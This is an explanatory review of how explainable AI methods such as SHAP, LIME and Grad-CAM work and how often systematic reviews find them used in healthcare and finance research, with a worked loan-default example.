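# Which explanation methods dominate AI research in healthcare and finance, and what surveys show about their use

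## What the main explanation methods do

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is a set of methods meant to show people why a computer model produced a particular output. Banks and hospitals have used statistical models for decades, and most of the older ones were simple enough to work through by hand. A loan officer could add up the points on a credit scorecard, and a doctor could calculate a patient's risk from a formula. Many newer models are black boxes, too complex for a person to follow from input to output. Some add up the results of hundreds of decision trees, and others are deep neural networks, which pass the data through many layers of arithmetic. To explain such models, XAI research in healthcare and finance relies heavily on a few methods: SHAP and LIME for tabular data (data in rows and columns, such as health records and loan files) and Grad-CAM for medical images.

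Whether the methods researchers use most suit a decision about a loan or a patient depends partly on what each method computes. Two explanations can look alike but come from different calculations. Even for a model with only two inputs, SHAP can rank debt first and LIME can rank income first for the same loan applicant, with no error in either calculation.

### Readable models and explanations added afterwards

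A lender or hospital that wants an explanation can either use an inherently interpretable model, which a person can read directly, or train a black box and then run a separate program on it to produce a post hoc explanation. SHAP, LIME and Grad-CAM are all post hoc methods. *Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025), a Bank for International Settlements paper on financial supervision, gives decision trees and generalised additive models as examples of inherently interpretable models.

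A decision tree is a chain of yes-or-no questions that ends in a prediction. Take a tree that predicts the risk that a borrower will default. Its first question separates low from high income, its second separates high from low debt, and the four endings carry four predictions:

- 40% for low income and high debt
- 20% for low income and low debt
- 10% for high income and high debt
- 5% for high income and low debt

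The user sees the path and the figure at the end of it, and there is nothing further to explain.

An additive model gives every input its own curve and adds up the results:

$$f(x)=\beta_0+f_1(x_1)+f_2(x_2)+\dots+f_d(x_d)$$

Here $\beta_0$ is a starting value and $f_i$ turns the value of input $i$ into points. A credit scorecard is an additive model that uses coarse steps in place of curves. The user sees how many points each input contributed. The model adds up these same points to make its prediction, so the explanation has perfect faithfulness, the field's term for how well an explanation matches what the model computes. An additive model could not reproduce the four predictions above, though, because low income raises the risk by 30 points when debt is high but only 15 when debt is low. Statisticians call this an interaction, and an additive model cannot represent it unless the designer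 adds a term for the pair of inputs.

Models that people can read directly become harder to follow as they grow. In *Explainable Machine Learning for Fraud Detection*, Psychoula, Gutmann and colleagues (2021) count decision trees as transparent only when they are small. Their model for spotting fraudulent card payments was gradient boosted, meaning each new tree corrects the errors of the trees before it. It had 100 trees up to 12 levels deep, and a single tree of that depth can have up to 4,096 end points. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite research estimating that people can take in at most about seven rules.

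A readable model can also misrepresent the data. In *Explainable AI for Trees*, Lundberg, Erion and colleagues (2019) simulated a health outcome that depended only on age and body mass index. As they made the true relationship less linear, a linear model began to put weight on irrelevant inputs. They conclude that a boosted tree model with a good post hoc explanation can be more interpretable than a linear model, even when the two are equally accurate. This is a fair criticism of linear models, but it applies less to additive models, which can fit curves.

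Explanations also differ in scope. A local explanation concerns one prediction, while a global explanation describes the model's behaviour over many cases. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues observe that developers, validators and regulators care more about global explanations, while a customer who wants to understand a credit decision needs a local one. A doctor treating one patient has much the same need as the customer.

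### SHAP

SHAP (short for Shapley additive explanations) is a feature attribution method, which means that it gives each input a share of the credit for a prediction. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, built it on the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a payout among players. Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, explain the rule with a company whose profit depends on which employees come to work that day. To find one employee's share, compare the profit with and without that person for every possible group of colleagues, and take a weighted average of the differences. In SHAP the inputs are the employees and the prediction is the profit. The formula is

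$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

where $N$ is the set of all $d$ inputs, $S$ is a group of inputs that leaves out input $i$, and $v(S)$ is the average prediction when only the inputs in $S$ have their actual values. The bracket holds what input $i$ adds to the group. The fraction looks forbidding but has a plain meaning, which Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, spell out: if the inputs arrive one at a time in random order, it is the probability that exactly the members of $S$ arrive before $i$. So $\phi_i$ is what the input adds on arrival, averaged over all orders.

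Most models cannot run with an input left blank, so SHAP needs reference data, a set of cases to compare with the one being explained. It fills the missing inputs with values from those cases and averages the predictions.

The loan model shows the whole calculation. Let the reference data be all applicants, of whom 80% have low income and, independently, 50% have high debt. With no information about an applicant, the prediction is the average over the four groups:

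$$0.4\times40+0.4\times20+0.1\times10+0.1\times5=25.5$$

This is the base value. For an applicant with low income and high debt, revealing only the income makes the average prediction $0.5\times40+0.5\times20=30$, because half of all applicants have high debt. Revealing only the debt makes it $0.8\times40+0.2\times10=34$, because 80% of applicants have low income. Revealing both makes the prediction 40. SHAP averages over the two orders in which these facts can be revealed.

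| Order of arrival | Added by low income | Added by high debt |
|---|---|---|
| Income, then debt | 30 − 25.5 = 4.5 | 40 − 30 = 10 |
| Debt, then income | 40 − 34 = 6 | 34 − 25.5 = 8.5 |
| Average (SHAP value) | 5.25 | 9.25 |

The two values sum to 14.5 percentage points, the difference between 40% and the base value of 25.5%. The user typically sees a chart in which two bars, the longer one for debt, climb from the base value to 40%.

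Debt ranks above income because of the reference data, even though income can move the risk by 30 points in this model. Four in five applicants have low income, so this person's low income barely sets them apart from the average, while their high debt sets them apart from half of the others.

Lundberg and Lee proved that, among methods that explain a prediction as a sum of credits, only Shapley values have three properties. The credits and the base value add up to the prediction (local accuracy). A missing input gets no credit (missingness). If the model changes so that an input contributes at least as much as before, whatever the other inputs are, its credit does not fall (consistency). The proof takes $v$ as given, but $v$ can be defined in more than one way. The marginal version fills in missing inputs without regard to the known ones, while the conditional version uses only values that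 plausibly go with the known ones. The two versions agree in the loan example because income and debt are independent there, but they differ when inputs are correlated, as they usually are. Sarpong and Commey report an ongoing dispute over which to use. One side holds that the conditional version confuses association with causation. The other, writing about risk management, objects that the marginal version tests the model on combinations that never occur, such as a 20-year-old with a thirty-year credit history.

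Cost is the other difficulty, because the number of groups $S$ doubles with every added input. KernelSHAP, from Lundberg and Lee's original paper, gets round this with a regression. It needs only the model's predictions, so it works on any model. The program switches inputs on and off in many patterns $z$, records the average prediction for each pattern, and fits a weighted sum $\phi_0+\sum_i\phi_i z_i$ to the results. Each pattern gets the weight

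$$\pi(z)=\frac{d-1}{\binom{d}{|z|}\,|z|\,(d-|z|)}$$

where $|z|$ is the number of inputs switched on. The weight is infinite when all inputs are off or all are on, which forces the fitted sum to hit the base value and the actual prediction exactly. In the loan example this leaves two patterns with a weight of ½ each. Income alone calls for a credit of 4.5 and debt alone for 8.5, but the two must add up to 14.5 and fall short by 1.5. Least squares splits the shortfall evenly, and out come 5.25 and 9.25 again.

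With 20 inputs there are over a million patterns, so in practice the program uses a sample of them. *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* (2026) notes that the estimate converges on the true value as the sample grows to cover every pattern. Computing time also increases with the size of the reference data. When Psychoula and colleagues explained one card payment scored by a random forest (a model that combines many separately trained decision trees), SHAP took 23 seconds with 600 reference cases and 222 seconds with 4,000.

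Computing exact Shapley values is feasible when an algorithm can exploit the model's structure, and *Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values* (2026) lists tree ensembles and linear models among the cases. The algorithm for trees is TreeSHAP, and *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (Lundberg, Erion and Lee, 2018) first gives a slow version of it. To find $v(S)$, this version goes down the tree from the top. Where the tree splits on an input in $S$, it follows the applicant's branch. Where the tree splits on any other input, it follows both branches and weights each by the share of training cases that went that way. For the loan tree with only the debt known, it follows both income branches with weights 0.8 and 0.2, which gives 34 as before.

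The fast version makes one pass down each tree and tracks the proportion of all possible groups of inputs, sorted by size, that would reach each ending. Its running time grows with $TLD^2$ instead of $TL2^M$, for $T$ trees with at most $L$ endings, depth $D$ and $M$ inputs. Lundberg and colleagues explained a prediction from 1,000 trees of depth 10 with 100 inputs in 0.08 seconds.

This version draws its averages from counts stored in the tree. It is the SHAP variant most people use on tree models, according to *Quadrature-TreeSHAP* (Wettenstein, Mitchell and Yu, 2026), but it can give different explanations for two trees that make identical predictions. A second variant averages over an explicit reference data set and takes longer. Wettenstein and colleagues have made the common variant up to 10.6 times faster on ordinary processors, and their code has replaced the older routine in XGBoost,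 a widely used program for boosted trees.

### LIME

LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) fits a simple model around one case to imitate the black box there. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, start by describing the case in terms a person can follow, such as the presence or absence of a word or of a patch of an image. The program then makes thousands of altered copies of the case and asks the black box for a prediction on each. Copies close to the original get a large weight and distant ones a small weight. The last step is to fit a short linear formula to the weighted predictions. In symbols, the explanation is the formula $g$ that minimises

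$$\sum_{z}\pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z)-g(z')\bigr)^2+\Omega(g),\qquad \pi_x(z)=\exp\!\bigl(-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2\bigr)$$

where $f(z)$ is the black box's prediction for a copy $z$, $z'$ is the simplified description of that copy, $D$ measures its distance from the original case $x$, and $\sigma$ sets how fast the weight fades. The term $\Omega$ keeps the formula short by allowing only a fixed number of inputs.

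In an example from Ribeiro and colleagues, a model predicts that a patient has flu, and a small chart shows the doctor that sneezing and headache are evidence for the diagnosis and the absence of fatigue is evidence against it.

A bare version of LIME for the loan model could query each of the four kinds of applicant once and halve the weight for every input that differs from the applicant with low income and high debt. The weights are then 1 for that applicant, ½ for each of the two kinds that differ in one respect, and ¼ for high income with low debt. The best-fitting formula is

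$$-1.7+25\times(\text{low income})+15\times(\text{high debt})$$

so income comes first, where SHAP put debt first. LIME's coefficients describe roughly what happens to the prediction when an input flips, and the number of other applicants who share the low income plays no part in this version. The formula also gives the applicant a risk of 38.3% instead of 40%. Lundberg and Lee trace such gaps to LIME's weights, which its designers chose by rule of thumb, and KernelSHAP is in effect LIME's regression with the weights that recover Shapley values.

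In *Explainable AI in Credit Risk Management*, Hadji Misheva, Hirsa and colleagues (2021) trained several models on records from Lending Club, a US platform for loans between individuals. They gave LIME the training data, the names of the inputs and outcomes, and a function that returns the model's probabilities. LIME returned the ten most influential inputs for each loan. For one loan that the model classed as "fully paid", total payments of $18,127.90, above a cut-off of $13,550.68, pushed the prediction towards repayment. So did the absence of recoveries, the money that a lender collects after writing a loan off. The loan's size, over $10,000, pushed weakly towards default.

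Payments and recoveries become known only after a lender has paid out the money, so they could not inform a decision on an application. Their place in the list helps explain why the model was right on more than 99% of test loans. It also suggests using LIME to find errors in the data, which has little to do with customers. Ribeiro and colleagues describe a medical data set in which the patient's ID number happened to predict the diagnosis. That error is hard to spot in the raw data but easy to spot when the ID number appears among the reasons for a prediction.

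### Feature importance and counterfactuals

Feature importance is a global ranking of inputs by how much the model relies on them. Lundberg and colleagues' 2018 paper on tree ensembles describes three common ways to compute it. Gain adds up how much the splits on an input reduced the model's error during training, and split count is the number of those splits. Permutation importance shuffles one input's column in the test data, for example giving applicants each other's incomes, and measures how much the error rises. The user sees a bar chart with one bar per input for the whole model.

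A fourth way is to compute SHAP values for every case and average their absolute values.

| Applicant | Share of applicants | Predicted risk | SHAP value of income | SHAP value of debt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low income, high debt | 40% | 40% | +5.25 | +9.25 |
| Low income, low debt | 40% | 20% | +3.75 | −9.25 |
| High income, high debt | 10% | 10% | −21 | +5.5 |
| High income, low debt | 10% | 5% | −15 | −5.5 |
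| Average size | | | 7.2 | 8.5 |

Debt ranks first globally by a small margin, but for the fifth of applicants with high income, income matters about three or four times as much as debt. Averages hide effects that are rare but large, so Lundberg and colleagues, in *Explainable AI for Trees*, keep the local values of every case and plot them together. In survey data on 14,407 Americans, they found uncommon risk factors for death that had large effects on the people who had them.

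A counterfactual explanation is the smallest change to a case that would have changed the decision. To find it, a search program takes the case, the model, the cut-off for the decision and a measure of how large a change is, then looks for the nearest case on the other side of the cut-off. The user reads the explanation as a sentence. In an example that Pérez-Cruz and colleagues quote, an applicant with an income of £30,000 is told that the lender would have approved the loan if their income had been £45,000.

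Suppose the lender in the running example refuses anyone with a predicted risk above 15%. If the applicant with low income and high debt paid off the debt, the risk would fall to 20% and the lender would still refuse. With a high income and the same debt, the risk would be 10% and the lender would approve the loan. The counterfactual explanation is therefore a higher income, although SHAP attributed most of the applicant's above-average risk to the debt. The SHAP chart correctly describes how this applicant differs from the average one, but an applicant who followed it as advice and paid off the debt would still be refused.

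### Heatmaps for images

A single pixel explains little on its own, so explanations of image models are usually heatmaps. Grad-CAM (gradient-weighted class activation mapping) marks the regions of an image that most raised a network's score for a chosen class. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (*Grad-CAM*, 2016) designed it for convolutional networks, which slide small filters across the image. Each filter, or channel, produces a feature map, a coarse grid of numbers that show where in the image the filter responded. Grad-CAM uses the maps from the last convolutional layer, because they capture fairly abstract patterns and still show where those patterns are.

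What goes in is the image, the trained network and a class, say "pneumonia" for a chest X-ray. The first step is to compute how much the score $y^c$ for class $c$ would change if each number in feature map $A^k$ rose slightly (the gradient), and to average these values over the $Z$ cells of the map. The result is one weight per channel:

$$\alpha_k^c=\frac{1}{Z}\sum_i\sum_j\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}$$

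The second step is to add up the maps, each multiplied by its weight, and keep only the positive part:

$$L^c=\mathrm{ReLU}\Bigl(\sum_k\alpha_k^c A^k\Bigr)$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Suppose two channels have weights 0.5 and −0.2. A cell where the maps have values 3 and 1 gets $0.5\times3-0.2\times1=1.3$ and shows up warm. A cell where they have values 0 and 2 gets −0.4, which becomes zero and stays blank. Selvaraju and colleagues drop the negative values because those regions probably belong to other classes, and they found that the maps located objects less well without this step. As a result, the doctor sees only evidence for the diagnosis, while SHAP and LIME also show evidence against it.

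The program then stretches the grid to the size of the image and lays it over the scan in colour. For the networks in the original paper the grid had 14 by 14 cells, so on an image 224 pixels wide each cell covers 16 by 16 pixels. The map can highlight part of a lung but not the fine outline of a lesion. Producing it takes one forward pass through the network and part of a backward one. *Survey of Explainable AI Techniques in Healthcare* (Chaddad, Peng and colleagues, 2023) explains that Grad-CAM improved on the earlier class activation mapping because it doesn't require developers to replace the network's final layers.

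Some networks contain attention layers, which give each part of the input a weight and pass on a weighted mixture. The network therefore computes the weights as part of making its prediction. An attention map shows them to the user as a heatmap over an image or as highlighted entries in a record. Chaddad and colleagues describe networks that link a region of a scan to the matching information in the patient's electronic health record. Because later layers transform the mixture, a large attention weight does not necessarily mean a large effect on the output. Unlike SHAP values, the weights also do not add up to the prediction.

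## Which methods lead in reviews of healthcare research

In reviews that cover healthcare broadly, SHAP is the most common explanation method and appears in more than half of the studies. In reviews of medical images, Grad-CAM is the most common, usually by a wide margin. Most of these figures come from systematic reviews, in which researchers search the literature by stated rules and tabulate what they find. Others come from scoping reviews, which use similar searches to map a field. A study that uses two methods normally counts under both, so the shares can add up to more than 100%.

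### Reviews across healthcare

*Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* (Shiddik, 2026) reviews 70 peer-reviewed studies from 2017 to 2025, found by searching six databases. SHAP appears in 38 of them (54%), LIME in 21 (30%), Grad-CAM in 16 (23%) and attention mechanisms in 14 (20%). Cancer was the most common subject, with 28 studies, followed by heart disease with 15.

Shiddik also sorted the studies by model type, with 17 using tree-based models and the other 53 using deep networks. At least 21 of the 38 SHAP studies must therefore involve deep networks. Tree-based models alone do not explain SHAP's lead in these studies, even though its fastest algorithm works only on such models.

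The 54% figure is a rough guide to how often SHAP comes up in this literature, and a poorer guide to how often researchers use it. Shiddik excluded opinion pieces and purely theoretical work, but five of the twelve studies it describes individually are reviews or surveys, one of which covers 448 articles. A survey that discusses SHAP therefore counts as much as a hospital model explained with SHAP. Shiddik also reports 1,200 initial search results, while the results listed for its six databases add up to 6,750.

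A stricter sample gives nearly the same ranking. *Explainable AI in healthcare* (Aravindkumar, Ramadoss and colleagues, 2026) covers 36 empirical studies from 2020 to 2025, excluding reviews and viewpoint pieces. Sixteen dealt with diagnosis, ten with imaging and ten with rehabilitation. SHAP appears in 21 of the 36 (58%), Grad-CAM in about 12 and LIME in about 11. Grad-CAM and LIME are in the opposite order in Shiddik's count, but only about one study separates them here.

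*Explainable AI in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Abbas, Jeong and Lee, 2025) reviewed studies of software that advises clinicians on diagnosis, risk or treatment. It covered studies from January 2018 to May 2025 and excluded any that scored below 5 on a ten-point quality checklist. SHAP was again the most frequent method in the remaining 62 studies, so weak papers are unlikely to explain its lead. LIME was popular for health records, Grad-CAM for radiology and pathology, and attention mechanisms for sequences such as heart recordings.

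### How the order reverses for images

Dental imaging shows the reversal clearly. *Explainable artificial intelligence in dental imaging* (Al-Hammad, Khatatbeh and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 61 studies published from 2022 to 2026, mostly on X-rays, three-dimensional scans and photographs of the mouth. Grad-CAM accounts for 36 of the 76 method uses it counted (47%), attention maps for 9, SHAP for 6 and LIME for 2. No study used Grad-CAM more than once, so 36 of the 61 studies (59%) used it, and this share of studies is the figure to compare with Shiddik's 23%.

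Grad-CAM's share is even larger in research on cancer imaging. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) for Cancer Classification in Medical Imaging* (Ghauth and Kustiawan, 2026) reviewed 46 studies from January 2020 to February 2026. Grad-CAM appears in 34 of them (74%), LIME in 15, Grad-CAM++ in 12 and SHAP in 10. Grad-CAM++ is a refinement of Grad-CAM meant to locate objects better, especially when an image contains several of the same class. Many other variants aim to fix known weaknesses of Grad-CAM, but most appear in only one or two of the studies. Ghauth and Kustiawan take this as a sign that researchers have yet to validate the newer variants widely.

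The contrast is sharpest between two narrower reviews. *A scoping review of AI in the classification of oral cancer* covers models that work on ordinary photographs. Of its 47 studies that used an explanation method, 31 used Grad-CAM, 3 used SHAP and 1 used LIME. In *Machine Learning for the Analysis of Healthy Lifestyle Data*, 21 of the 22 studies that used an explanation method chose SHAP, and the other used LIME. The lifestyle researchers typically presented their results as a ranked chart of about 20 inputs.

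*Explainable artificial intelligence in breast cancer detection and risk prediction* (Ghasemi, Hashtarkhani and colleagues, 2024) reviews 30 studies from January 2017 to July 2023. Thirteen used SHAP, the most common method, followed by LIME with 5, class activation mapping (CAM, the forerunner of Grad-CAM) with 5 and Grad-CAM with 4. All ten studies that used CAM, Grad-CAM or Grad-CAM++ analyzed images. Of the 13 SHAP studies, 11 analyzed patient records, blood tests or genetic data. The other two converted images into numbers first. One of them measured the texture of ultrasound scans and fed the measurements to decision trees.

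Which explanation method leads depends on the form in which the data reach the model, and some studies of scans give the model tabular data. *Explainable AI in Cancer Imaging* (Fotopoulos, 2026), a scoping review of 371 studies of cancer scans published from 2017 to 2024, counted families of methods. Of the 305 studies that relied on post hoc explanations alone, 163 (53%) used visualisations such as heatmaps and 111 (36%) used feature relevance, the family to which SHAP belongs. The share for feature relevance looks high for a review of images, probably because 67 of the 371 studies used classical machine learning, mostly on radiomics (numerical measurements of a tumour's shape and texture, taken from the scan), and another 37 combined classical models with deep networks.

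Some studies depart from this split by using Grad-CAM on data other than images, or SHAP in image analysis. Aravindkumar and colleagues describe rehabilitation studies that applied a one-dimensional version of Grad-CAM to recordings of patients' movements, where the heatmap marks moments in time instead of places in a picture. In *A systematic review of machine learning approaches for MRI-based brain tumor analysis*, only 40 of 213 studies used any explanation method. The review's list names the method for seven of these, of which four used SHAP and three used Grad-CAM. One of the SHAP studies used a network to turn the scan into numerical features and a boosted tree model to make the prediction from them.

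The table puts the reviews with counts for all three methods on the same footing, as shares of studies.

| Review | Subject | Years covered | Studies | A study counts under | SHAP | LIME | Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shiddik | Healthcare in general | 2017–2025 | 70 | Every method it uses | 54% | 30% | 23% |
| Aravindkumar and colleagues | Imaging, diagnosis, rehabilitation | 2020–2025 | 36 | Every method it uses | 58% | about 31% | about 33% |
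| Ghasemi and colleagues | Breast cancer | January 2017–July 2023 | 30 | One method only | 43% | 17% | 13% |
| Al-Hammad and colleagues | Dental images | 2022–2026 | 61 | Every method it uses | 10% | 3% | 59% |
| Ghauth and Kustiawan | Cancer images | January 2020–February 2026 | 46 | Every method it uses | 22% | 33% | 74% |

The first three rows depend on how many imaging studies were in the sample. Only 10 of Aravindkumar and colleagues' 36 studies are in their imaging group, and Grad-CAM would have ranked higher in a sample with more of them.

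### How often papers combine methods

Estimates of how many papers use two or more methods vary widely. Aravindkumar and colleagues report that many of their 36 papers did, typically pairing SHAP or Grad-CAM with LIME, and their counts for these three methods add up to about 44. Ghauth and Kustiawan's counts for all methods add up to about 100 uses in 46 cancer imaging studies, or more than two per study. Sixty of those uses were of Grad-CAM and its variants, so many researchers were comparing one heatmap with another. Ghauth and Kustiawan also excluded papers that did not evaluate their explanations, and papers that do evaluate them may be more likely to try several methods.

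Combinations are less common without that filter. Al-Hammad and colleagues list 61 dental studies, of which ten used more than one method, and five of those ten paired Grad-CAM with attention maps. Fotopoulos put only 13 of 305 post hoc studies in the category for combinations. That probably undercounts papers with two methods, because a paper with two kinds of heatmap would fall under one family and not count as a combination.

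Researchers mostly combine methods to check one explanation against another. Abbas and colleagues report that SHAP and LIME often appeared together for this purpose, and that some studies compared Grad-CAM heatmaps with regions that clinicians had marked.

Comparing a heatmap with a doctor's markings is more informative than checking whether SHAP and LIME agree. The two methods can disagree without either being wrong, as they did in the loan example, and their agreement is only mildly reassuring because both probe the same model in much the same way. A doctor's markings add outside information, but the comparison tests whether the model focused on a sensible area and gives little evidence of whether the heatmap is faithful to the model.

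The studies that combine methods also don't show which method is better. Al-Hammad and colleagues found that the dental studies using several methods included no planned comparisons of faithfulness, robustness or effects on clinicians. In a more useful example from the breast cancer review by Ghasemi and colleagues, one group ran LIME and Grad-CAM side by side on breast masses that their model had misclassified, to find out why.

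### How the order has changed

In the breast cancer review, SHAP became more common than LIME between 2021 and 2023. Among the studies published in 2021, two used SHAP and two used LIME. Among those from 2023, seven used SHAP and two used LIME, though the search covered only up to July. None of the SHAP studies dates from before 2021, although Lundberg and Lee published the method in 2017. The counts are small, but the rise in SHAP may have been steeper than they suggest, because Ghasemi and colleagues left out some studies with few or no citations, which tends to remove recent papers.

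Among the heatmap methods, Grad-CAM replaced the earlier CAM. In the breast cancer review, all five CAM studies date from 2019 to 2021, while four of the five studies that used Grad-CAM or Grad-CAM++ date from 2022 or 2023. In the later dental review, only 2 of 61 studies used plain CAM.

SHAP already led in 2023 by about as much as it does now. Its share is 43% in the breast cancer review and 54% and 58% in the two general ones, but much of that gap comes from the counting method. Ghasemi and colleagues listed each study under one method, although one of their LIME studies and one of their Grad-CAM studies also used a form of SHAP. Counting those two raises SHAP's share to 15 of 30, or 50%.

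The volume of research has changed far more than the ranking of methods. More than half of the 371 cancer imaging studies that Fotopoulos reviewed were published in 2024, and SHAP use in the lifestyle review rose sharply in 2025. A count that weights every study equally therefore mostly reflects which methods researchers used in the past two or three years.

### What the reviews report about clinicians and regulation

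Researchers checked these explanations with clinicians in at most about half of the studies. In the dental review, which gives the most detailed account, clinicians or other experts reviewed the explanations in 28 of the 61 studies. Sixteen studies included a reader study, in which clinicians or other readers assess cases or the model's output in a structured way. Three studies evaluated usability and one measured trust.

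Al-Hammad and colleagues distinguish between having an expert judge whether a heatmap is anatomically plausible and running a reader study to measure whether clinicians make better decisions with it than without it. A plausible heatmap might not change clinicians' decisions, or might lead them to rely on the model when they shouldn't.

In 56 of the 61 dental studies, researchers checked whether the highlighted region was in a sensible place, mostly by eye. None tested faithfulness, which Al-Hammad and colleagues regard as a fundamental gap because a heatmap that covers the expected tooth can reassure a dentist even if that region had little to do with the prediction. They also judged 48 of the 61 studies to be at high risk of bias.

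Fotopoulos found a similar pattern in the larger cancer imaging review. Of its 371 studies, 193 validated their explanations in some way and 178 did not. Experts or users judged the explanations in 104 of the 193, 74 mixed several approaches, and only 10 relied on quantitative measures. Ghauth and Kustiawan likewise found heavy reliance on visual inspection, even though they had selected studies that evaluated their explanations. Ghasemi and colleagues write that oncologists had not evaluated the explanations in the breast cancer studies. Abbas and colleagues describe an absence of real-world tests of fidelity, trust or usability across the 62 studies of clinical decision support.

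These checks are even weaker when the data come from a single hospital. Aravindkumar and colleagues describe a network trained to detect pneumonia on chest X-rays. It used metal tokens specific to each hospital as a stand-in for how common the disease was there. Its overall accuracy was high, but it did poorly on images from elsewhere. A faithful heatmap could expose such a shortcut. But a heatmap that looks right on images from one hospital may look quite different on images from another, and only 2 of the 61 dental studies tested their model on data from a different institution or region.

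Researchers give regulation even less attention than they give clinicians. Shiddik found that 12 of 70 studies explicitly addressed ethical or regulatory matters. Those 12 include studies of bias, fairness, patient consent and accountability, so fewer may well have dealt with regulation itself. Aravindkumar and colleagues found that few studies compared explanations across demographic groups or hospitals, although such comparisons would be most likely to reveal unequal treatment of patients.

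Part of the reason may be that so little of this research reaches patients. Fotopoulos notes that the European Union's AI Act of 2024 classes AI in digital products for cancer diagnosis as high-risk, which requires transparency and human oversight. But only 45 of the 371 cancer imaging studies reported building their model into a decision support system, and few of those reached clinical use. For most of the others, whether SHAP or Grad-CAM would satisfy a regulator was not yet an issue.

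## Which methods lead in reviews of finance research

SHAP is the most common single explanation method in finance research too, but its lead is smaller than in healthcare. Finance researchers often build a model that people can read instead of adding a separate explanation, especially when the model is for lending. The evidence is also weaker than in healthcare, because several reviews rank the methods without giving counts.

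### Methods and tasks from 2005 to 2022

The most detailed counts come from Černevičienė and Kabašinskas (2024), in *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) in finance*. They searched the academic databases Scopus and Web of Science and narrowed 773 results to 138 articles published from 2005 to 2022. About 80% of these date from 2020 or later, and 44% deal with credit management.

They report that 45% of the articles used feature relevance, the family that includes SHAP and feature importance. Another 18% used simplification, which approximates a complex model with a simpler one such as a set of rules, and 15% used local methods such as LIME and counterfactuals. Their list of individual methods has 137 entries, each with one label. The table below sorts those entries by financial purpose. A few could go in more than one row, so the smaller figures are approximate.

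| Purpose | Entries | SHAP | Several methods combined | Readable models and rules | Feature importance | Counterfactuals | LIME | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit and lending | 66 | 10 | 13 | 20 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 7 |
| Fraud detection | 10 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Price forecasting | 17 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Portfolios and investment | 12 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
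| Other purposes | 32 | 7 | 10 | 7 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 6 |
| Total | 137 | 27 | 29 | 33 | 17 | 7 | 5 | 19 |

SHAP's 27 entries are 20% of the total, but its true share is higher because some of the 29 articles that combined several methods also used it. Even if all 29 did, its share would be 41%, compared with 54% and 58% in the two general healthcare reviews. Part of that gap arises because the healthcare reviews run to 2025. SHAP's share was 43% in the breast cancer review by Ghasemi and colleagues, which is more comparable because it ends in 2023 and also gives each study one label.

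Readable models and rules together have 33 entries, compared with 27 for SHAP. Five of the 33 entries extract rules from an already trained model, which makes them post hoc explanations. Excluding those five leaves 28, still one more than SHAP.

In their abstract, Černevičienė and Kabašinskas name feature importance, SHAP and rule-based methods as the most used, but in their conclusion they name LIME and SHAP. Their list supports the abstract, with only five entries for LIME alone.

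### How the choice differs by task

In credit and lending, readable models and rules have twice as many entries as SHAP. Much of this research is meant to make scorecards and similar models more accurate while keeping them readable. Dumitrescu, Hué and colleagues (2022), for example, used short decision trees to create new inputs for a logistic regression, the standard formula behind many scorecards. A short tree can capture an interaction like the one in the loan example.

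All seven counterfactual entries concern credit. This makes sense because a refused applicant can sometimes act on the explanation, whereas no one can change past share prices. One tool lets users explore possible changes on screen, and another accounts for cause and effect so that the changes it recommends are realistic. An eighth counterfactual study, on bankruptcy, is listed among the combinations.

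Yeo, van der Heever and colleagues (2023) covered 69 papers in *A Comprehensive Review on Financial Explainable AI*. They noticed that most explained why a prediction was made, not what would have changed it, so they deliberately searched for counterfactual papers. Counterfactuals would be even rarer in a sample collected without that search. They also tried to cover each category of method reasonably well, so their sample is a poor guide to how popular each method is.

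No method accounts for more than two of the ten entries on fraud, and one of the ten articles is about inflated telephone traffic, not banking. Several of these studies built a method for the task. One explained why a deep network had flagged a card payment as fraudulent. It extracted patterns in the cardholder's behaviour, used boosted trees to find informative combinations of inputs, and then fitted a linear formula to the network's behaviour around that payment. The last step resembles LIME, but the combinations let the formula follow a curved boundary that ordinary LIME would approximate with a straight one.

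For price forecasting, SHAP and feature importance have four entries each. Researchers used SHAP to explain predictions of crude oil prices and of large falls in the S&P 500 share index. LIME has two entries, one of them a model that forecast share prices from news headlines. LIME suits headlines because it can show investors which words influenced the forecast.

SHAP has its largest share in portfolio choice, with five of 12 entries. In one study it explained how an automated investment adviser had weighted a portfolio. SHAP can also help build a model. In a study of loans to small and medium-sized firms, researchers used Shapley values to remove the least useful inputs one by one, and found that a few balance sheet figures could predict default accurately. This study adds to SHAP's count in lending, although using SHAP this way does not tell a firm why it was refused a loan.

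Grad-CAM, the leading method in medical imaging, is almost absent from finance research because finance has few images. The exception is a system that recognises banknotes and detects counterfeits. Ordinary Grad-CAM sometimes produced a blank map for this system, which can happen when the average gradient for a feature map is negative. The system's developers changed the method to use the positive gradients pixel by pixel, so that regions with some evidence for the class still showed up.

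### Which models researchers explain

Černevičienė and Kabašinskas found that neural networks, XGBoost and random forests were the three black-box models researchers most often tried to explain. The model researchers use partly determines which explanation method they choose. Of the 27 SHAP entries, 11 explain boosted trees, two explain random forests, five explain neural networks, eight cover several types of model and one concerns an optimisation method. TreeSHAP's speed probably helps explain why so many of these entries involve trees.

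Attention is a much more restricted method, since a bank that uses XGBoost, for example, has no attention weights to show. Counts of explanation methods tend to miss readable models, partly because those models need no separate explanation.

Another review covers 60 articles published from 2010 to 2021, chosen from 2,022 search results in leading finance, information systems and computer science outlets. Of the 60 articles, 26 used readable models and 32 used post hoc explanations, with some using both. Decision trees were the most common readable model, used in 12 articles. Readable models were at least as common as post hoc explanations in every year up to 2018 except 2012, but in 2021, 11 articles used post hoc explanations and three used readable models.

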